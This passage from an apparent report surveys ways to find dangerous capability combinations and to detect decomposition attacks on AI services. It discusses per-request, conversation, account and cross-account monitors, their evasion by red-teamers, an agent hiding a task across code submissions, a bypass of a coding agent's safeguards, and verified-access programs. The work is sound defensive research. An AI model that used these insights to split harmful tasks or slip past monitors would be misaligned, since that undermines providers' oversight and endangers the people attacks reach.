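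Ou and colleagues tried the tool on part of a real network with about 700 users. It found that an outsider could reach the users' files through a flaw in a software library that handles images. The same machines had three other flaws, but only someone who already had access could exploit them, and the administrators trusted their users. Once the administrators had patched the library, the tool found no remaining violation. They could leave the other three flaws unpatched and avoid restarting machines that often ran for months. Analysing combinations can therefore save work as well as reveal problems, by identifying flaws that don't lead to a violation.

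The analysis took 15.8 seconds for a simulated network of 2,000 computers, after a separate scan that took about four minutes on a typical machine. It is fast because it assumes attackers never lose anything they have gained, so the software can derive each gain only once and ignore the order of the steps. A method that tracks every possible sequence of states can take exponentially more time as the network grows.

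The assumption suits some gains better than others. If the party organisers hide the budget sheet on Tuesday, Priya may still remember the code she saw on Monday. But if she relied on a colleague's password, the colleague could change it, and the analysis would then include a leak that could no longer happen. Such mistakes waste the defender's time but don't hide an attack.

Under the assumption, an analyst can miss an attack that depends on something being absent, such as an approval rule that someone has switched off, unless they list the absence itself as a gain. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* argues that methods relying on the assumption cannot represent real-world situations, and presents a technique meant to be more expressive than those methods but faster than tracking every state.

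Administrators can also use MulVAL to test the effect of undiscovered flaws. The tool adds an imaginary flaw to each program in turn and repeats the analysis, so the number of combinations becomes a problem again when administrators test several flaws at once. For 1,000 computers running 20 kinds of program, the analysis took 12 seconds with one imaginary flaw and 273 seconds with two, because 20 programs form 190 pairs.

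MulVAL could handle 84% of the flaws listed for Red Hat Linux, the system it was built for. It left out flaws that leak or alter information without giving the attacker greater privileges. This is a serious omission for studying composed attacks, because in many of them, such as the identification of Governor Weld's hospital record, the attacker gains only information.

### Covering many small combinations at once

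Software testers also face large numbers of combinations, but they usually don't know what fault they are looking for, so they can't work backward from it. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and underline. Each effect can be on or off, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

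A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of settings for any small group of options. Any three of the text effects can be combined in eight ways, from all off to all on. The guide gives 13 tests that cover all eight for every group of three.

The guide's 13 tests can cover every three-way setting because each test sets all ten effects at once. Ten effects form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight possible settings, so there are 960 settings to cover. Each test covers 120 of them, one per group, so at least eight tests are needed. The guide's list has 13 because some settings appear in more than one test.

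The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

*v*ᵗ log *n*

where *n* is the number of options, *v* is the number of values each can take and *t* is the size of the groups. Adding options costs little, since going from 10 to 100 options only doubles the logarithm. Covering larger groups costs much more. Going from groups of three to groups of four doubles the number of tests for on/off options and multiplies it by ten for options with ten values each.

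Testing small combinations is worthwhile if most failures involve only a few factors. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) reviewed earlier studies of other software and 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. A single factor triggered 67% of the NASA failures, and combinations of up to three accounted for 98%. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. None of the failures they reviewed needed more than six.

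They say testers can never know in advance how many factors a system's faults will involve, so six is not a guaranteed limit. They also say the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, still gives a range of one to six factors for nearly all failures and says there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

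### Whether attacks are as simple as bugs

Some security flaws follow the same pattern. NIST reviewed more than 3,000 reports of buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. A single factor seemed to cause more than 90% of them, and two or three factors the rest. *Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, Leithner and colleagues, 2026) surveys ten years of research on using these methods to find vulnerabilities.

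But the buffer overflow figures only cover what it takes to trigger one flaw in one program, and a whole attack may need many more steps. Anthropic matched the 2025 espionage campaign to 30 techniques, and DecompBench's split tasks have three to nine parts. Tests that cover every group of three capabilities could therefore miss the full set that an attack requires.

Attacks also differ from software failures because a faulty program can fail whenever the wrong settings occur together, whatever the user is trying to do, while a set of permissions does no harm until someone uses it for a harmful purpose. If having the permissions were enough, testers would not need a covering array. In the capability closure model, adding a capability never makes an unsafe set safe, so one test with everything switched on would include every dangerous combination. DecompBench's simulated company already offered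 its full range of services, but the researchers still had to work out the attacks.

Attackers also choose their combinations. The NASA engineers didn't plan their mistakes, so past errors may be a reasonable guide to future ones. But an attacker who finds the short combinations blocked can look for a longer one, and statistics about accidental failures don't limit how long it might be.

Another difficulty is knowing the right result for each test. Kuhn and colleagues say that generating 1,000 tests is of little help if nobody can determine what the software should do in each one. A crash is easy to recognise, but someone has to decide whether an edit to a payroll table was routine bookkeeping or fraud. Covering arrays therefore seem better suited to checking the ordinary software around an AI agent, such as the rules that control its access to files. NIST describes tools that generate both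 the tests and their correct results from a written access policy.

### The order of steps

A covering array does not account for the order of steps, which can matter for safety. For example, under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent that has read the web should lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal records.

NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* describes a version of the method for such cases, called a sequence covering array. Its example is a factory system in which operators connect or start six devices. The devices can be ordered in 720 ways, but ten tests are enough to cover every relative order of any three. Ten devices have 3,628,800 possible orders and need only 14 tests. Other events may come between the three, because NIST's reviews of failure reports found that failures usually depended on whether one event had happened before another, not whether it came immediately before.

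Sequence testing works best when steps can happen in any order. The steps of an attack often depend on one another (an attacker must find a file before forwarding it), so many of the orders to be tested could never occur. Order also stops mattering where attackers keep everything they gain, as MulVAL assumes. Sequence tests are therefore most useful for systems that revoke permissions partway through a task.

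### Attacks proposed by people and models

DecompBench used hand-written templates to give its tasks a purpose, which random chains lack, and reduced hundreds of millions of possible combinations to 253 tasks that a real attacker might want to carry out. The result depends on what the template writers thought of. They wrote 29 templates for data theft, the most of any category, but only five for attacks on software code and its suppliers. Filling in and filtering the templates then changed the balance, and data theft makes up no more than 13% of the finished tasks. A red team that reports how many templates it wrote for each kind of harm may therefore give a misleading picture of what it tested.

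Using a language model to filter out implausible chains removes nonsense, but it may also remove attacks that nobody has tried, because these can look implausible too. The filter is therefore most likely to make mistakes on new combinations, which defenders most need to know about.

Models can also generate the ideas, although most may be useless. Brown and colleagues, for example, discarded 99% of their generated questions. Most of the work is then checking, so a red team that can check results automatically has a large advantage.

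An automated attacker can do better if it learns from each attempt, as AgentLAB's attacker was designed to do. The best evidence for this is the 2025 study of twelve published defences, most of which looked strong until researchers adapted their attacks to each one.

Models found combinations with even less guidance in AISI's hardest cyber range, where a faulty router let them skip a stage. A search limited to AISI's own plan of the network would have missed that shortcut. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, a hundred runs would cost roughly $17,000, which many companies could afford.

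An attack graph shows every route into a system that its rules allow. A successful run by a model reveals a single route, and a defender who closes it still doesn't know how many others remain. Failed runs prove even less, because a test can miss a route that exists. For example, Johann Rehberger found a way past Claude Code's auto mode that a test commissioned by Anthropic had missed.

### What each method needs, misses and costs

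| Method | What testers need beforehand | What it tends to miss | Cost in a published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack trees | A goal, and people who know the system | Attacks that nobody thinks of | Possibly several months of additions by different people |
| MulVAL | Attack rules, data on flaws and settings, and a policy on permitted access | Steps that no rule describes, and flaws that only leak or alter information | 15.8 seconds for 2,000 computers, after scanning them |
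| Covering arrays | A list of options and values, and the right result for each test | Larger combinations, and harm that depends on how someone uses the options | 13 tests for every three-way setting of ten on/off options |
| Attacks proposed by people or models | A goal, and a way to tell whether an attack succeeded | Attacks that seem implausible or resemble nothing familiar | About 36 hours per agent for DecompBench's split tasks, after people had written 101 templates |

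The quickest method, MulVAL, requires the most knowledge beforehand. It can search thousands of computers in seconds because people have already written rules describing how attacks work. These rules cover general methods of attack rather than particular flaws, so administrators can reuse rules written for another network. A company that connects an AI agent to its own mixture of tools has no shared rules like these and would have to write many itself.

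Proposals from people or models require less preparation and can reveal a step that no rule describes, which can then make the other methods more complete. Schneier notes that an attack tree is reusable, so an analyst who finds a new branch for one product can add it to the tree for any larger system that uses the product.

### When to search again

The results of any of these searches can go out of date. Schneier advises recalculating a tree whenever the system changes or someone discovers a new vulnerability, and notes that costs also change as attacks become easier. Ou and colleagues recommend running MulVAL again whenever a computer reports new settings or a database lists a new flaw, which is practical because each run takes seconds.

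Testers rarely need to repeat a slower search in full. If DecompBench's company gained a 336th capability, testers would need to check only the combinations that include it. These would be 335 new pairs and 55,945 new sets of three, one for each existing pair. At DecompBench's pace, checking those sets of three would take 332 days, compared with 101 years for all sets of three. If the new capability also changed how the old ones work together, testers would need to recheck the old combinations too.

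Spera makes a similar argument about the list of capabilities that a system could reach or safely acquire. Recomputing the list takes time proportional to the total number of capabilities, while updating it takes time proportional to the number that a change affects. If a new tool affected five of 335 capabilities, updating the list would take an estimated 1/67 of the time needed to recompute it. Spera also proves that the software must check every input of a rule to confirm that the rule applies. Even with faster updates, the list can still omit safe additions, as the three-capability example showed.

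In the closure model, removing a capability requires no new search, because every subset of a safe set is safe. In practice, a team should be more careful, because what it removes may be a monitor or an approval step, and McLean showed that even restricting what a machine may do can make it leak secrets.

Red teams may need to repeat the search even when the defender's system hasn't changed. A newly released model may complete a step that no attacker could complete before, or find a chain that earlier models missed. A tool such as MulVAL, which relies on attack rules, would keep producing the same results until someone added the new step to those rules.

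### Publishing a list of dangerous combinations

A complete list of minimal unsafe sets would help defenders, who could check each new permission against it. It would also help attackers, because each entry contains exactly the capabilities an attack requires.

Publishing a single software flaw can also help attackers, but the maker can often fix it first. Administrators of the network that Ou and colleagues studied patched the vulnerable library after their tool identified it. A combination of features that all work as intended may have no fix, or only one that removes something customers want, so publishing it could give attackers a lasting advantage.

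Keeping everything secret also hinders defenders. MulVAL depends on public databases of flaws, and security teams use MITRE's public catalogue of intruders' techniques to plan their defences. Anthropic published no technical indicators of the 2025 espionage campaign, so defenders couldn't search their own networks for signs of it.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* describes how the researchers built DecompBench and reports the overall results, but acknowledges that the tasks could teach attackers to disguise harmful aims or help them train agents to pursue those aims. The researchers therefore planned to control access to the dataset after peer review, with terms of use and guidance on defence and monitoring. But they also chose a Creative Commons licence that normally lets anyone who has the material share it with credit, so the controls may do more to limit who first receives the dataset than to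 prevent further sharing.

Evaluators can also share a conclusion without the method behind it. Schneier explains that someone who uses a product in a larger system needs only the value at the top of its attack tree, such as the cost of the cheapest attack, not the branches underneath. He suggests this would suit a national security agency that wants to limit who knows how attacks work. An evaluator could similarly report that a combination reaches a forbidden outcome and roughly what the attack would cost, but give the details only to those who can block it.

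Finding those people can be difficult when an attack uses several companies' products. Anthropic could share its findings about the dating-app scheme because it knew which other companies' models the operators had used. A red team that finds a dangerous combination of widely available tools may need to notify dozens of makers, and none of them may consider its own product at fault.

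## Detecting a combination when each part looks ordinary

A company that can't remove every dangerous combination from its products can still try to detect when someone uses one. Its success depends largely on how much activity it can examine together, which might be a single request, a request and its answer, a whole conversation, one account's full history, or the activity of many accounts. Examining more can reveal combinations that a narrower check misses, but it usually costs more and exposes more of what harmless users do.

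A monitor's recall is the share of attacks it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity it flags. Any monitor can raise its recall by flagging more activity, so judging its performance requires both figures.

### One request or one exchange

A monitor that sees one request at a time has little evidence of an attack when every request is ordinary. In the 2025 benchmark of split tasks, a safety classifier with this limitation did only somewhat better than guessing.

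A monitor has more evidence when it checks the request and the answer together. An answer that looks innocent alone may be plainly harmful beside the question that produced it. Anthropic used to check prompts with one classifier and answers with another, so the answer classifier had no access to the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the replacement, an exchange classifier that checks the answer alongside the prompt while the model is still writing and can stop the answer partway.

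Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of them.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
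| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but cost 50% more to run. Red-teamers found only 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

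The final version uses little compute because a probe checks traffic first and passes only about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing, so it adds almost no work. For the traffic it passes on, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

An exchange classifier can help detect a task split up within a single prompt, but not one whose pieces arrive in separate requests, where each exchange is harmless on its own.

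### One conversation

Each time a message arrives, a sequential monitor reads the conversation so far and assesses what the requests would accomplish together. Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight monitors of this kind in 2025. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested several versions on 582 conversations in which a user splits up a harmful task and 583 harmless conversations.

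The fairest comparison is between two monitors that evaluated the agent's latest action. The one given only the current message caught 78.4% of the attacks, and the one given the whole conversation caught 94.3%. A third monitor, closer to the 2025 design, evaluated the tasks together instead of the agent's action and caught 95.6%. The researchers allowed each monitor a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

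Monitoring a whole conversation takes more computation than checking each message separately. If a conversation has 20 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads the conversation from the beginning after each new message processes the equivalent of 210 messages instead of 20. Providers can avoid some of this by reusing earlier computation.

Sequential monitors also tend to raise the alarm early. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each attack, from the agent's first harmful step to the action that achieved the attacker's goal. The version closer to the 2025 design raised its first alarm inside the window in only 16.6% of attacks, and nearly all the mistimed alarms came before it. This figure overstates the problem, because the monitor often reacted to the user's message just before the agent acted on it, which is a good moment for a provider to step in. Pramod and colleagues inspected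 21 early alarms from their monitors and found only one that came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

Refusals are a more serious problem. The researchers also wrote versions of the conversations in which the model refused at the point where it would otherwise have begun to do harm. In most cases, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. The users had asked for something harmful, so a provider might still want to know about them, but an alarm adds little protection once the model has refused.

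The framing of the monitor's task also mattered. The version that caught 95.6% of split tasks scored only 0.52 on prompt injection, where guessing scores 0.5. A version that had the same view of the conversation but judged the agent's actions scored 0.985. One AI model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated their tools, and nobody adapted the attacks to the monitors, so a determined attacker might do better than these figures suggest.

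### One account

A sequential monitor loses its evidence when the user starts a new conversation. A monitor that tracks the account can keep evidence from earlier conversations. It might have connected the later sessions in which the Iranian attacker asked Claude for smaller pieces of surveillance software, if those sessions came from the same account.

Researchers call a monitor stateful if it judges a request together with earlier ones. Its effectiveness depends on what it records about those earlier requests, as well as how much. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, but one that tracked how suspicious signs built up caught it.

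An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. A whole office may share an account, which can make several harmless jobs look like parts of a single plan, and one attacker may have several accounts.

### Many accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares activity across accounts quickly enough to block a request before the model answers it. Brown and three of the other researchers had also worked on the 2025 benchmark. The new monitor works in four steps:

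1. A standard monitor reads the request with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It adds the conversation to the group with the closest average embedding or, if no group is close enough, starts a new one.
3. Each group keeps its suspicious members, without duplicates, and the system adds up the highest scores.
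4. If the total is high enough, or the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, a second language model reads the request alongside related ones and decides whether to allow it.

Suppose the second model reads a group's requests side by side only if the group's four highest scores total at least 2. Four accounts each make a request that scores 0.55, too low to attract attention alone. The four scores total 2.2, so the second model reads the requests together.

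Grouping also keeps the work manageable. With 100,000 earlier conversations in 1,000 groups, the system needs 1,000 comparisons instead of 100,000 to place a new request.

To test the monitor, the researchers hid attacks based on 50 hacking exercises among harmless coding and web-chat sessions. They used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one and repeated the test five times with fresh harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

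| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, set to flag more | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account, set to flag more | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-account monitor therefore caught more attacks for the same number of false blocks, or caused fewer than half as many false blocks for the same recall. At the setting in the last row, its time to detection was also about 30% shorter, at 25.4 attacker steps compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. This measure counts a missed attack as lasting its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

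About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than they did with the standard monitor, because few of them reached the second model.

Brown and colleagues report that the cross-account monitor's advantage over the standard monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and their table fits this. With ten harmless conversations per harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while blocking at most about 3% of harmless conversations. With 100, it had to block 4.3% to catch 85%. The standard monitor judges each conversation separately, so extra harmless traffic shouldn't change its rates. The cross-account monitor probably does worse because more harmless conversations that resemble attacks end up in its groups. A popular service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the study doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain.

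Six red-teamers who knew fully how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking successive versions of it, making more than 100,000 attempts. They found that the system sometimes divided one attack between neighbouring groups, and that ambiguous examples stayed in a group too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems. They also found that the monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reuse variants of the same trick across accounts.

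The second model may be a weak point because it reads text that attackers have written. The red team tried to mislead it in 644 sessions, and the monitor caught 528 (82%). Brown and colleagues say their system does not solve the problem and that an attacker who works hard enough at concealment can still complete part of a task.

A provider can also look for related requests without using account information. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to give similar embeddings to pieces of the same harmful task, even when they concern different subjects. The system generally blocks a request if its embedding is close enough to an earlier request's. It interrupted more than 76% of attacks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers before it.

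TwinGate's false-positive rate looks much lower than the cross-account monitor's, but it is measured per request, not per conversation. If each request has a 0.2% chance of a false block, a conversation of ten requests has about a 2% chance of at least one.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a share π of conversations is harmful, and the monitor has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are correct is

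π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and uses the cross-account monitor at the setting that caught 65.8% of attacks and blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations. The table uses 65.8% as the catch rate for single conversations, which overstates the monitor's performance because the test counted a whole attack as caught after one block.

| Harmful conversations per million | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Alarms that are correct |
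|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,580 | 14,553 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 658 | 14,685 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 66 | 14,699 | 0.45% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row, and only the amount of misuse changes. In the last row, about one alarm in 224 is correct. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need more than 1,200 hours to review a single day's alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0066%, more than 200 times lower than the measured rate.

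The alarms are still useful as a first filter. They reduce a million conversations to fewer than 15,000 and raise the harmful share from 0.01% to 0.45%. Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the harmful conversations and clears 99% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. It would leave about 59 harmful and 147 harmless conversations, few enough for people to read.

A provider should match its response to these odds. When only one alarm in 224 is right, refusing a single request is much easier to defend than closing an account, because a mistaken refusal is only a small inconvenience.

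### When a service cannot link requests

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a service cannot link requests to whoever combines the answers, a monitor that sees only requests cannot both provide robust protection and keep false blocks rare.

Two of these researchers had also worked on TwinGate. They retested it alongside an adaptation of the cross-account monitor, allowing false blocks on at most 1% of harmless requests for the abilities attackers needed and 0.5% of unrelated requests. In the main test, neither monitor stopped any attacks at the settings the researchers had chosen beforehand. This test was harder than the one by Brown and colleagues, which used ordinary sessions as harmless traffic without matching them to the attackers' requests. However, the tasks were artificial, and the study doesn't show how often real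 attackers stay unlinkable.

The remedies give the service information that isn't in the requests, or limit what people can do with the answers. Reliable identity checks can show that several requests come from the same person. Payment requirements and rate limits make it harder to keep starting over under new identities. A provider can also restrict an agent's tools or run it in an isolated environment. These restrictions work on actions inside systems that the provider or its customer controls, but not on text that a user can copy and use elsewhere.

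### Verified access

Some AI companies now ask people to prove who they are before doing sensitive security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes Claude's safeguards for approved users at three levels:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
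| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic normally requires users in the program to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

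OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that users who passed the strictest checks would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security tasks. Anthropic was then giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. The companies' approaches have since become more alike, as Anthropic now includes newer Mythos models in all three tiers and OpenAI has released its latest security models more cautiously. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, and Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber was at first available only to a small number of approved customers.

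Verifying users helps a monitor link requests to people more reliably, and it also means that attackers account for a larger share of the requests from unverified users. Suppose a service receives 1,000 borderline security requests a day, 990 from professionals and 10 from attackers. If the professionals behind 900 of the requests get verified, the remaining 100 include all 10 from attackers, so the harmful share rises from 1% to 10%. The provider can then be stricter with unverified users while blocking far fewer professionals than if it were strict with everyone.

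But Anthropic does not require verification for everyday tasks such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws, so an attacker whose requests all look like everyday tasks would never have to apply. Verified accounts also attract thieves because their safeguards are weaker. The activist who broke into at least 14 political and media organisations ran Claude with stolen access keys. Anthropic requires organisations in all three tiers to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop allowing these keys for Defense Access when customers connect directly to its API.

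### Sharing warnings between companies

A cross-account monitor covers only one company's customers. If three companies each hold two weak signs of the same attack, none may have enough to start a review, even though all six signs together would be enough. Companies can help one another after an investigation, as Anthropic did in the dating-app case.

More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Signing it is much easier than giving a competitor details of suspicious accounts, which may include customers' private conversations.

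Companies would do better to share confirmed cases than raw alarms. If one alarm in 224 is correct, sharing them all would spread 223 mistakes for every real attack. A security researcher wrongly flagged by one company could then lose access to several services. Confirmed cases arrive later, but they can help other companies find the rest of an operation or recognise the next one. They can also include technical indicators for defenders to search for.

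### Privacy and legitimate researchers

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". The description fits cross-account monitors especially well because they compare every user's conversations with other people's and keep the suspicious ones. Someone with no connection to an attacker may have a conversation stored and reread because it resembles part of an attack.

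One reply is that software makes most of these comparisons and only suspicious groups get a closer reading. A provider can also collect less, as TwinGate does by ignoring accounts and internet addresses, though it still keeps a numerical record of every request. But the provider may need the missing information to link an attacker's requests.

Verified access is more intrusive for each person but affects fewer people, since ordinary users don't have to apply. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention and plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud systems they control. Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could let researchers prove to the AI company that a trusted body has checked them, without giving the company their names. These credentials would help a monitor only if they showed that two requests came from the same holder, so users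 would still give up some privacy.

Legitimate researchers face other obstacles. Individuals can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are, and a small testing firm without an established credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Those concerns are reasonable, but acting on them can exclude honest people because of where or for whom they work. Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards still block some permitted work by approved users.

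Approval can be quick for someone with a public record. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and the company approved about three hours later. The writer thought the block was right but suspected that approval depended on published work tied to a particular organisation. A capable newcomer may have no published work or affiliation.

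Delays matter because defenders are trying to fix flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes a "defender's window", a limited time to equip defenders before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. While they wait, applicants can use the generally available models, and Anthropic lets those who qualify for a lower tier use that tier while the company reviews the rest of their application. Like attackers, applicants can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, where these companies could not monitor the work.
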